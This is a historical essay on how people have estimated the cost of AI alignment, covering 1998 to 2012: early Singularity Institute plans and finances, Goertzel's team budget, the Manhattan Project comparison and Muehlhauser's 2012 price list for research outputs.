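# What it would cost to solve AI alignment: budgets, estimates and funders' reasoning since 1998

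## What is being priced

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. The fear is that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could take control away from humans, perhaps permanently. Since the late 1990s, programmers, donors and, more recently, economists have tried to estimate the cost of preventing this. Their figures range from a few hundred thousand dollars a year for one small institute to more than one percent of a country's economic output. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because people have priced different things and called them all the cost of alignment.

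The oldest of these figures, from 1998, is based on seeing the job as a software project. The early term, "friendly AI", came from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. It meant a very capable AI built so that its goals are good for people. "Alignment" is now the usual term. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015 and, just afterwards, described its subject in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* as the technical problems of long-term AI safety.

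Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. As a funder, it had to decide how much to give, while MIRI had to tell donors how much it needed. Much of the argument between the two sides took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good.

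### Five quantities

A hypothetical group of twenty researchers, each costing $250,000 a year, helps to distinguish the quantities. All figures for this group are made up for illustration.

The group's *programme budget* is what it spends whether or not it succeeds, which is $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. Anyone with access to the payroll can check that number, but nobody can use it to work out whether ten years will be enough or what success would be worth. MIRI acknowledges this in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which says that donors who want to buy "a specific known product" should give it less money.

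The *cost of a solution* is the total spent by the time alignment is solved. If the problem turns out to need 2,000 researcher-years of this kind of work, that work will cost $500 million, and the group's ten years will cover a tenth of it. If other groups have also spent $300 million on ideas that failed, the total is $800 million, because the cost of a solution includes failed work. The programme budget would equal the cost of a solution only if the group solved the whole problem alone and on schedule.

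Donors usually want to know the *return on the next dollar*, meaning how much one more dollar raises the chance of success or lowers the risk. They sometimes measure it in basis points of risk. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. If the first $50 million cuts that probability by one percentage point, or 100 basis points, the price is $500,000 per basis point. If a second $50 million goes to weaker researchers with weaker ideas and cuts the risk by only 20 basis points, the price rises to $2.5 million per basis point. A donor who arrives after the first $50 million should use the $2.5 million figure, even though the average price across both is lower.

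*Willingness to pay* is the most it would be worth spending to remove a risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, explained the arithmetic in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, so society should pay up to $100,000 to spare one person a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $86,000. For a thousand people who each face that risk, the sum is $100 million, regardless of what a remedy costs or whether one exists.

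People do confuse willingness to pay with return. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) summarised Jones's research paper as a case for spending 1 to 8 percent of American GDP a year. A commenter who had not read the paper noticed that the summary left out "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". That omission matters because a large willingness to pay justifies a large budget only if the money reduces the risk. Whether it does is a separate assumption, which Jones's model does contain.

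Finally, some people set a safety budget as a *share of AI spending*, a fraction of what companies or governments spend on building AI. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI and gives 1% of it to safety can pay for two groups of twenty. When its AI spending reaches $10 billion, the same rule pays for twenty such groups, even if nobody has learned anything more about how hard alignment is. The rule is attractive because people can state it, and check whether a company follows it, without any idea of what a solution would cost.

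### A request for the total

In November 2019, a user named WikipediaEA directly asked Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher and recruiter at MIRI, what solving alignment would cost. Shlegeris was taking questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in an AMA ("ask me anything") that his colleague Rob Bensinger announced in *EA Forum AMA* (2019). The user told him to suppose that an aligned AGI, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, exists, and asked for his point estimate, in dollars and "across all human history", of the total cost of having aligned it. For comparison, the user cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Wikipedia, it cost $21–23 billion in 2018 dollars, of which only about 3.7%, or $786 million, went to research and development.

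Ben Pace, another participant in the thread, replied instead of Shlegeris. Pace liked the question but doubted that he had a sensible answer. He thought progress was, for the present, "entirely a question of getting good people doing helpful conceptual work". He expected that aligning the AI would later take a lot of funding, but he had no sense of how much, or even whether it was more or less than everything Open Philanthropy then had. The thread produced no figure, only a guess that spending would be small while people worked out what to do and large once they had to do it.

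WikipediaEA also asked Shlegeris how much progress MIRI would make if it spent all its savings in a single year, and he answered that it would probably be less than two normal years' worth. Asked to compare donations to MIRI with donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-run risks, he reviewed two rounds of the fund's grants. He thought about 40% were half as good as money for MIRI, about 40% were equally good and 7% were three times as good, and he scored the 3% he wished nobody had made at minus one. The weighted sum is 0.78, so he put the fund at 78% of MIRI's value, and told readers to take this with a grain of salt. He could make this comparison without estimating what alignment will cost in total.

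The question also covers only futures in which people succeed, because it starts from an aligned AGI that already exists. Suppose, again for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy and cost $1 billion or to be hard and cost $1 trillion, and that in the hard case time runs out before anyone solves it. Alignment will then have cost $1 billion in every future that has an aligned AGI, so $1 billion is the correct answer to the question. But a planner who budgeted $1 billion would fail half the time.

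### Why the total is so hard to state

Nobody agrees on what would count as solving AI alignment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, offers one of the more careful definitions in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He starts from two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a future where AIs that seek power against the intentions of their makers and users become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI far better than any human expert at almost any cognitive task. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents safely but can use them only for a narrow range of work, such as mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. They *solve* it if they build them, keep control and can safely use their main abilities.

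These outcomes would cost very different amounts. Avoiding the problem might take little alignment research, and the main loss would be benefits given up or obtained more slowly. Solving it means paying for whatever research makes the agents safe to use. Carlsmith also lists standards stricter than his own. Safety "at all scales" would mean being able to continue safely up to the most powerful AI that anyone could possibly build. "Fully competitive" safety would mean doing so while keeping pace with the most reckless developer. "Permanent" safety would mean never losing control at any later date, and if that takes continuing work, there is no final total. His own standard leaves these harder tasks for later, when people could have a safe superintelligence to help them. It also allows for a case in which one developer solves the problem but catastrophe still follows because somebody else's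 AI is already out of control.

In the AMA, Shlegeris doubted that "solving the alignment problem" was a clear way to state the goal. With a first rocket to the moon, he said, the interesting question is whether it gets there, not whether somebody has solved "rocket alignment" beforehand. Another participant asked what evidence would persuade him that the field needed no more work. He said there would have to be clear plans that hold up even for superintelligent AI and that the leading projects could easily adopt. But he found it hard to imagine being convinced that this had been achieved, just as with being convinced that an operating system is secure. This makes alignment hard to price, since it is not clear when to stop adding up the spending.

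There is also no agreement on how long the work would take. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, describes a field with no consensus on how to tackle the problem or on which parts of it matter most. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who explains that people usually settle technical disputes by trying things and watching them fail, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the decisive failures may come too late to learn from. Shlegeris estimated in 2019 that at least half the experts would think any given research direction misguided. If those experts are right even some of the time, past spending is a poor measure of progress. The 2,000 researcher-years in the illustration could as easily have been 200 or 200,000, which would make the total $50 million or $50 billion.

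The price of a researcher-year is uncertain too. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls learning to build superintelligence safely "plausibly a huge amount of difficult work" that may have to happen very fast, and he hopes AI systems can do much of it. If they did, the main expense would be computing, so an estimate based on salaries would use the wrong unit cost, and the amount of work would still be unknown.

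Alignment work is also hard to separate from building the AI. Shlegeris came nearest to naming a sum in a passing example, in which the only way to align a system might be to spend "an extra billion dollars on human feedback", that is, on people who judge an AI's outputs so that developers can train it on their judgments. But companies pay for human feedback anyway, because it makes their products more useful, so it is unclear how much of that spending to count as alignment. One answer is to count only the extra spending, which is close to what Carlsmith and others call the "alignment tax": the additional time and resources needed to make an AI safe. If a safe system costs $11 billion and an unsafe one of equal ability would have cost $10 billion, the tax is $1 billion. However, calculating the tax requires knowing the price of the unsafe system, which a careful developer will never build.

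### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

WikipediaEA's comparison with the Manhattan Project has the same boundary problem. Research and development made up 3.7% of the project's cost, and most of the rest went on building and running the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Someone who thinks of alignment as a matter of ideas will compare it to the $786 million spent on research and development, while someone who expects it to involve huge training runs and many human raters will use the total of $21–23 billion, which is about 27 times larger.

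The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, slightly more than Wikipedia's figure after adjusting for inflation. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. The final cost was about fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, even though the project's managers knew exactly what they were trying to make. Some of the money paid for separate uranium and plutonium facilities, because it was unclear which production method would work. The early estimate did not limit spending, because in early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funds.

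Analysts at the Congressional Research Service asked whether the Manhattan Project and the moon landing were good models for energy research, and their reservations apply fairly well to alignment. The Manhattan Project had a single clear goal, and a test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 showed that the plutonium bomb worked. Federal energy research had at least three goals that sometimes conflicted: a diversity of sources, commercial viability and environmental protection. It had cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years and was still going. On Carlsmith's account, alignment also has conflicting goals, since pursuing AI's benefits is what puts safety at risk.

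The customer also differs. The government built the bomb for its own use, whereas energy technology and AI systems mostly have to find buyers in the private sector. Alignment methods therefore have to be cheap enough for competing companies to use, and a method that works in the laboratory could still fail if it makes the product too slow or expensive.

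## Pricing friendly AI as a software project, 1998 to 2010

A member of the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology discussed overcoming human biological limits, passed on a claim that automating the workforce would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 2 November, in *Re: Technology evolves, ergo automation evolves, until...*, that he could build a transhuman intelligence, an AI smarter than any human, for the same estimated price. He was nineteen, and he was making fun of the range. He thought people quote such figures for exotic technology much as builders quote two weeks for a basement that will take six months. He might have believed $400 billion, or a builder who said three weeks, presumably because a less usual figure suggests that somebody has calculated it.

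Eugene Leitl (1998), another member of the list, took the offer seriously. He asked how Yudkowsky would do it, especially at the low end of about $1 billion, and wanted a schedule that took account of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Leitl also objected to the words "I could build", saying that on a project of that size Yudkowsky would be an administrator and a team would build the AI.

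When Yudkowsky answered on 7 November, he gave no schedule and called the number "a Pure Intuitive figure". He had reached it by guessing how many programmers and how much time it would take to do everything in his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In September, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) had announced that the document was about half complete and said the rest might take another two weeks.

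The $1 billion figure is an intuition that nobody can check, but it does imply a team size. At an illustrative $100,000 per programmer per year, it pays for 10,000 programmer-years, or a thousand people for ten years. This puts numbers on Leitl's point about teams, which Yudkowsky only partly answered. He found organisations harder to design than computer architectures, but he thought he could design enough of one to free himself for the technical work.

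The range was wide because it covered different projects. One was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves its own design until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky called that a "quick kill", so the low end of the range was presumably for that project. If it proved impossible, he would work through a series of ways to make people or groups smarter, from software that pools their judgments to brain surgery, and use each to develop the next. He gave no separate figure for making the result friendly, and Leitl did not ask for one.

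### The Plan to Singularity

In *Plan in Advance*, Yudkowsky (1996) asked his fellow Extropians for complete action plans at every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion. He expected that someone rich would eventually take up the cause, and he wanted "hard figures" ready when that happened. He ended up writing the plan himself. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced it on 1 January 2000, with an estimate of the cost of getting started and a target date of 2010.

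*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) laid out a route to the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The route began with two open-source projects, a new programming language called Flare and a general architecture for AI called Aicore. Businesses would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to write, an industry would grow up around it, and that industry's expertise would feed into Elisson, the seed AI. A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the work that volunteers and companies would not do. Yudkowsky gave the institute's costs in several different chapters.

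| Money | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $0 | Three part-time volunteers and very slow progress |
| $1,000 to $15,000 | Legal fees for a non-profit that could apply for grants but had no staff |
| About $30,000 | A launch, with a return to part-time work if no further money came |
| $100,000 to start, $300,000 for three years | Two programmers, one on Flare and one (himself) on Aicore |
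| A couple of million dollars | A few days on a rented supercomputer for the final AI |
| Around $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist and central offices |
| $100 million to $1 billion, or more | The whole route, perhaps fast enough to beat the deadline |

Yudkowsky warned that the larger figures might be wrong even in their order of magnitude, because he had found almost nothing online about what non-profits cost to run. He used the Foresight Institute for scale, a nanotechnology non-profit that spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999. He therefore based the upper lines of the table on what an institute could do at each size, rather than adding up the cost of the work a seed AI requires.

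The line for two programmers was better supported, since he derived it from minimum, likely and maximum figures for what they would need. It comes to $100,000 a year, or at most $50,000 per programmer. He included three years of funding so there would be enough to finish the work. He did not expect two people to reach the Singularity; their job was to produce something that would attract volunteers and grants.

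Hardware had only recently become an expense. In October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had sketched a hoped-for future in which the final AI ran on the whole planet's spare computer time, donated for a day. Yudkowsky dropped the idea of running it across the internet because such a public attempt would invite regulation or protest. The remaining option was to rent a supercomputer quietly. If the best machine available was too small, the team would continue its research and try again when a better one appeared.

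The most expensive stage of the plan starts at a tenth of the 1998 minimum, but much of that reduction came from leaving out work to be done outside the institute. Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers and a whole industry to share the labour. Their time would have been part of the cost of a solution, but his table lists only programme budgets, so the two estimates may have implied the same amount of work.

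After the institute opened in July 2000, he changed his mind about how to do that work. According to a note at the head of the plan, in a version last modified in April 2001, a private research team would now design the seed AI, without an open-source effort and perhaps without an AI industry. He also thought the job might take fewer resources than he had believed, thanks to a better understanding of seed AI. The expected price had therefore fallen, even though the project had lost the outside labour that had made it affordable. He kept the older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

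Yudkowsky also based the target date on the threat of nanotechnology rather than on the workload. He feared that nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. At the current rate of progress, he expected nanotechnology around 2010 and AI around 2020, so AI had to arrive ten years early. He allowed four years to get a substantial number of users for Aicore and six for everything else, but called any detailed schedule beyond the first versions "pointless and unrealistic". He thought an institute at the $10 million stage could take Flare and Aicore as far as they needed to go if it had indefinite time, so the larger sums would mostly buy speed.

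### Safety without a budget line

Nobody in the plan has the job of making the AI safe. Yudkowsky wanted to avert nanotechnological war and saw a smarter-than-human AI as the remedy, so by his reasoning any money that brought AI closer was also spent on safety. Later alignment researchers mostly see faster progress in AI as a source of the danger.

Yudkowsky left the decision about what the AI would want to whoever knew most about the seed AI, the same person who would settle any other feature of the design. He was satisfied that such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. He worried more about interference. His nightmare was that the institute's board would lose its nerve when the AI was nearly ready, or insist on something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which he thought unworkable. His plan included contract terms that would let the engineers leave with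 their code if this happened.

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a public statement in which the young institute took a similar position. ("Grey goo" is the imagined result of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.) The institute said that transhuman minds built to its own design would be friendly to humanity, and that it would not exist if it believed otherwise. It expected its AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, with the date depending heavily on funding. On this view, money affected when the AI would arrive but not whether it would be friendly.

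An estimate can leave out safety in this way if a team that understands minds well enough to build one would also know how to give it good goals. Making the AI friendly would then add only the cost of a few design decisions. If friendliness needs its own research, the 1998 and 2000 figures are too low by the cost of that research, and moving fast may reduce the cost of building AI without reducing the cost of making it friendly.

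Yudkowsky moved towards the second view soon after the institute opened. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) dealt with how to design an AI's goals. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it with his two earlier design papers among the main publications of 1998 to 2002. He gave his reasons in essays written in 2008. He had once assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would know better than us what is right. Around 2000 he began to work on the possibility that this was false and that an AI would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, good or bad. The more he studied the problem, the harder it looked. He could not estimate how much research it would take, and the institute had roughly one person to work on it.

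### What the institute spent

*SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011) covers the institute's finances from 2002 to 2009. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor with no ties to the institute, went through its tax filings to decide whether to give. The institute was tiny for the first half of that period, and at the end of 2004 it held about $32,450, close to the sum with which Yudkowsky had proposed to launch the effort. Donations rose from 2006, and in 2007 three people gave $323,000: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The 2007 gifts exceeded the plan's three-year budget for two programmers.

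The institute spent most of the money on other things. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research, and from 2006 a salary. Flare, which the plan had ranked as the easier project, ended in 2003, according to Timelines Wiki. The milestones Reinhart lists for 2005 to 2009 are essays, papers, talks, a website, a fellowship programme and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with no AI software among them. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about as much as a year of the two-programmer plan.

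Pay is the only item in the plan that readers can compare with later records. The 2009 filing lists Yudkowsky's salary as $95,000, which he explained included his first month's pay for 2010 because the payroll company had paid it early. Twelve months' pay would then have been about $88,000, compared with the $50,000 or less that the plan allowed for a programmer. Inflation explains some of the difference. Reinhart, who had guessed that the salary was about $70,000, still thought Yudkowsky could have earned more as a software developer in industry.

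In 2009 the institute also reported a theft of $118,803, more than the plan's annual budget for its two programmers. According to Reinhart, it ran a surplus in every year except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a year of spending at the current rate. A few large donors supplied most of the income, much as Yudkowsky had predicted in 2000, but they gave far less than $10 million.

The larger estimates were still untested at the end of 2010, because nobody had funded the stages that were supposed to lead to a seed AI and Yudkowsky no longer thought that building one quickly was the right aim. The record does undermine the idea that a small, well-specified project would grow on its own. Flare was meant to have a usable public version within a year and a self-sustaining community within three. When GiveWell (2011) asked about room for more funding, the institute was still laying the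 groundwork for a project that it thought could cost several million dollars a year.

### Goertzel's thirty-three people

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel gave a much more explicit estimate. Enthusiasts often asked him what it would take to go really fast, and whether he needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he answered that he needed 33 people. Goertzel was an AI researcher whom Reinhart lists as the institute's director of research in 2009, though his own work went into a design called CogPrime and OpenCog, the open-source software that implemented it. He had just finished a 900-page book on the design with co-authors.

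Goertzel wanted ten AI programmers, five people to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines, five for robotics and five to build a virtual world in which the AI could learn. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation brought the total to 30. Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager completed the team of 33. At $130,000 each, including overheads, the payroll comes to $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million.

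He also estimated that the same project would cost perhaps $35 million in Silicon Valley. Outside the United States it would cost $13 million, or $10 million if he hired more people locally. Moving abroad would only halve the bill because he would still have to pay experienced Americans enough to cover their expenses at home.

Goertzel expected the $25 million to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly a small child's general understanding, which could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. He thought getting from there to a scientist of Nobel quality might not take much longer, but he did not include that step in the price. The toddler alone might take three years or eight, and eight years at the same rate would cost $40 million.

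None of the 33 had safety as a job. An anonymous commenter was glad that Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had solved the problem of friendliness and a self-improving system would bring the end closer. The commenter didn't want a nearly finished AGI to exist until the theory was complete. Goertzel replied that a solution by mathematics or philosophy alone, without building and experimenting, seemed "pretty fanciful". He also thought humanity would probably ruin itself with some other technology unless a beneficial AI watched over it. So he put safety and construction in one budget. Yudkowsky had done the same in 2000 because he trusted the engineers' understanding, whereas Goertzel expected to learn how to make AI safe from the early systems.

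The disagreement affects the cost of friendly AI as well as the risk. If Goertzel was right, the $25 million included a good deal of safety research, because the AI toddler was itself the experiment. On the commenter's view, the money would only make the problem more urgent, and making AI friendly would cost extra.

In 2009 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had suggested backing several teams instead of one. His impression was that the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of being safe. Legg called this "betting on one horse" and expected it to fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and taking on new ones with new ideas. General work on safety would continue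 in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

A funder who followed Legg would need a different kind of budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the parent organisation backs five teams of Goertzel's size for two years, at $50 million, and then keeps only the best for another three, at $15 million. The AI costs $65 million, of which the winning team spends $25 million. Safety research would be an additional cost, low for years and then high for as long as the final design required. Legg's scheme depends on noticing serious progress early enough to change course. If a system could improve itself very quickly, as Yudkowsky expected, there might not be enough time to spend the larger safety budget.

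### What a headcount can show

Goertzel estimated the cost by multiplying the number of people by their pay and the number of years. Anyone could dispute the first two numbers by looking at job advertisements. The result is of some use to donors whether or not CogPrime works, since a donor with $1 million could see that it would not pay for the team, and one with $10 million could see the case for hiring abroad. But the five-year figure depends on CogPrime working, because it estimates how far the design is from a mind, and nobody had built a mind to compare it with.

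Goertzel's own history gives some reason to doubt his estimate. He had been refining the design since about 1996, and from 1998 to 2001 he worked on it with a 45-person research team at a company called Webmind, a larger team than he now wanted. Since then he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of it. An estimate of the remaining work should shrink as the work gets done, yet he acknowledged that his answer on cost had hardly changed in five years and that he did not expect it to change much in the next five. He explained that commercial projects had determined which parts got built, and that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities. The second point is fair, but it means the fraction completed is a poor guide to the time left.

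The calculation also assumes that the project succeeds. If a donor thought a design had a one in ten chance of working, and could try many equally good designs in turn at $25 million each, the expected cost of a success would be $250 million. Overruns would add to that. Yudkowsky's rule for basements turns two weeks into six months, a factor of thirteen. At that rate, Goertzel's project would take 65 years and cost $325 million. The rule was a joke, but the Manhattan Project's actual overrun was slightly more than thirteenfold.

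Some of what the project needed had no set price. Yudkowsky quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Only the last item can be priced, at about $6.6 billion in 2008 dollars. Yudkowsky hoped to supply much of the genius himself, and if he was not enough, his only suggestion was to search as widely as possible for others. A larger budget pays for a wider search, but there is no way to tell from the budget how many people would have to be considered.

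Researchers can ask experts how funding would affect AI progress without having a design for the AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes how researchers did this at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on general AI. They asked participants when AI would pass a series of tests, from finishing third grade to doing Nobel-quality research, both with and without billions of dollars in extra funding. The replies are still guesses about the effect of money, but experts can answer that more of it would make no difference, which nobody can learn by multiplying salaries by years.

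Headcount is an even weaker basis for estimating the cost of friendliness. Goertzel could at least name a milestone that a donor would recognise, an on-screen character doing something clever with blocks. Nobody had an equivalent for an AI whose goals would stay good once it was smarter than its makers. If a toddler-level AI shared its blocks, that would have been poor evidence, and without a test for success nobody could estimate how many years of work to budget for.

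## What the Singularity Institute said it needed, 2011 to 2015

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, asked the Singularity Institute how it spent its money and whether it wanted more. He spoke to Jasen Murray, who ran its fellowship programme, and to some of Murray's colleagues, who then added corrections to his notes. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

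Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, around $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, for a total of $226,000. The fellowship programme gave visitors room and board, and paid a few of them $1,500 a month. It cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, but attracted almost enough donations to cover its cost. After salaries and the fellowship programme, less than $100,000 was left for everything else.

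Karnofsky wanted to know whether much more money would let the institute do much more. The staff had no immediate plans for extra money. They were thinking about better premises, and Vassar wanted to set up a panel of experts to interpret research on confusing subjects such as nutrition, though the panel might not be part of the institute. They liked to have a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire. The "several million dollars per year" was for a later project to build a friendly AI, once they had the right groundwork and team, neither of which they had yet.

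### Why it asked for so little

People at the Singularity Institute thought that AI could end the human race, but they had just told a charity evaluator that they could manage on the money they had. One reason is that their work was cheap. One of their main research questions was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal, and at that stage they worked mostly on paper and in conversation. Even that was going slowly, because Yudkowsky was busy turning his online essays into two books on rationality. He hoped to meet possible members of a friendly AI team at a conference that Google was hosting.

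The institute also lacked credibility, which money alone could not provide. Karnofsky accepted many of its most controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity. But he saw few achievements to show that it had the right people, and the experts he thought better able to judge its arguments mostly ignored or rejected them. He was considering whether to tell its existing donors to stop giving.

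Karnofsky suggested that a group with rare insights into AI should be able to sell speech recognition or translation software along the way, for profit and prestige. The staff feared that any generally useful knowledge about AI would help somebody else build an unfriendly AI first, so by their own reasoning the most obvious way to pay for their work was too dangerous.

The institute's staff also declined to argue from the size of the stakes. Some people had told Karnofsky that the project was worth funding even at an infinitesimal chance of success. He called this a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly does not exist. The staff agreed with him. Since that argument would justify any budget, rejecting it meant they had to explain what each additional dollar would do.

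### Twice the budget

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan*, published in August 2011, described two levels of funding. At the first level, income would stay the same. Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to friendly AI research, the institute would redesign its website, and four to eight outside researchers would join as associates. At the second level, annual fundraising would rise by $500,000 and stay there, roughly doubling the budget to $1 million.

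The extra $500,000 was to pay for two full-time researchers, a two-week summer school for students who did well in mathematics and computing olympiads, large prizes for solving important problems, visiting professors and workshops. The plan has no prices for each item. At the salaries in Karnofsky's notes, two researchers would cost between $72,000 and $160,000 before overheads, so at least $340,000 would go on finding and involving other people. The plan has no third level with a friendly AI team.

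The plan describes the institute as the world's only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It also proposes lines of credit to cover "recurring cash-flow pinches" when the institute had to pay salaries or rent a hall. For an organisation with such cash-flow problems, an extra $500,000 a year was an ambitious request, though small compared with the problem it wanted to solve.

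### The price list of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was soon running it. In May and June 2012, shortly after Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, he wrote a series of posts for its supporters, each with a concrete proposal, and collected them in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (Muehlhauser, 2012). His estimates included these:

| What donations would buy | Staff time | Money |
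|---|---|---|
| A scholarly wiki on AI risk | 1,920 hours, worth about $48,000 | $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, $30,000 for the site |
| A document setting out the open problems in friendly AI | Two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's | $40,000 |
| A paper by an established academic | Comments on outlines and drafts | $20,000, going by a grant already made |
| A ten-page primer on a crucial topic | 80 hours from the main author | $5,000 |
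| A translation of a primer | None given | $2,000 |
| Steps towards a friendly AI team | None given | None given |

He also wrote proposals for doing strategic research, building a community of researchers, making AI developers more conscious of safety and reaching talented young mathematicians.

The wiki was the largest item with a price. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed about 110 articles, most of which would contain unpublished research that existed only in private documents and in the heads of a few people. The total was $462,000 over two years, or about $4,200 an article. Muehlhauser called his numbers ballpark figures. The staff time is doubtful, because he gave it as 80 hours a week for 24 months but totaled it as 1,920 hours, which is 80 hours a month. If he meant 80 hours a week, the staff time would be more than 8,300 hours and the wiki would cost about $620,000,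 more than the institute spent in a year.

Kaj Sotala, one of the readers, liked the idea but found it hard to say whether anyone should fund it without knowing what else the money could do. Almost any use of money can sound attractive, he wrote, and anyone setting a budget has to ask which use is best. Muehlhauser quoted him at the start of the next proposal and went on listing alternatives. The list helped donors choose between a wiki and a paper, but Muehlhauser had priced documents rather than the reduction in risk he promised in his title.

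Muehlhauser could cite an actual price for a commissioned paper. The institute had given the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how a rational agent should choose, and required her to publish it in one of ten named philosophy journals. Outside referees would therefore judge the work, which partly answered Karnofsky's complaint about credibility. At that price, the $500,000 in the strategic plan would buy 25 papers.

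The open-problems document shows how early the research was, since nobody could sensibly estimate the cost of solving the problems until they had been listed. According to Muehlhauser, people who became convinced that friendly AI mattered often asked first what the technical research agenda was, and the institute had not explained much of it. He thought much of it should stay secret, for the same reason one might keep the DNA of an engineered virus secret. For the rest, Yudkowsky would spend a month writing the problems up informally, and a team of researchers would then spend several months putting them into academic form. The document would cost about $57,000, including $13,000 for two months of Yudkowsky's time at about $80,000 a year and just under $4,000 for Muehlhauser's share at the wiki's rate of $25 an hour.

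Readers could argue with prices like these. One, going by what a publisher paid its translators, thought $2,000 was far too much for translating a short primer and suggested closer to $100 for all the languages together. Another wanted to double the design budget. Nobody could check the cost of the friendly AI team in the same way.

### The item without a price

*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012) divides the job into improving the Singularity Institute and finding people for the team. The first part includes a bookkeeper, a better website, an endowment to pay core researchers, and advice from people who had run research groups at places such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Muehlhauser called these boring but "incredibly important" and said they all cost money, but he did not say how much.

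He wanted "superhero mathematicians" with the ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would also be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed that no hedge fund or Google could hire them away once they had dangerous knowledge. He thought there might be almost no such people on Earth, so the institute would have to create some. It would find people with the mathematical ability, train them in rationality and AI risk, pick out those who became committed, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

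The cost of finding the team depends heavily on what share of candidates are good enough. If a three-month trial costs $15,000 in pay, for example, finding each member would cost $75,000 when one candidate in five is good enough and $1.5 million when only one in a hundred is. Muehlhauser gave no pass rate, and the institute had never run the process. He also did not estimate the team's size, its pay or how many years it would need, so the post gives too little information for a calculation like Goertzel's in 2010.

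Comments under the post give some evidence of what hiring such people might cost. A silver medallist from the informatics olympiad said that companies, mostly in finance and technology, had approached him throughout his four years as an undergraduate. A gold medallist in mathematics said that no company had done so in twenty years. Both described only their own experience, but if the first is more typical, a salary of $36,000 to $80,000 would have made it hard to compete with hedge funds.

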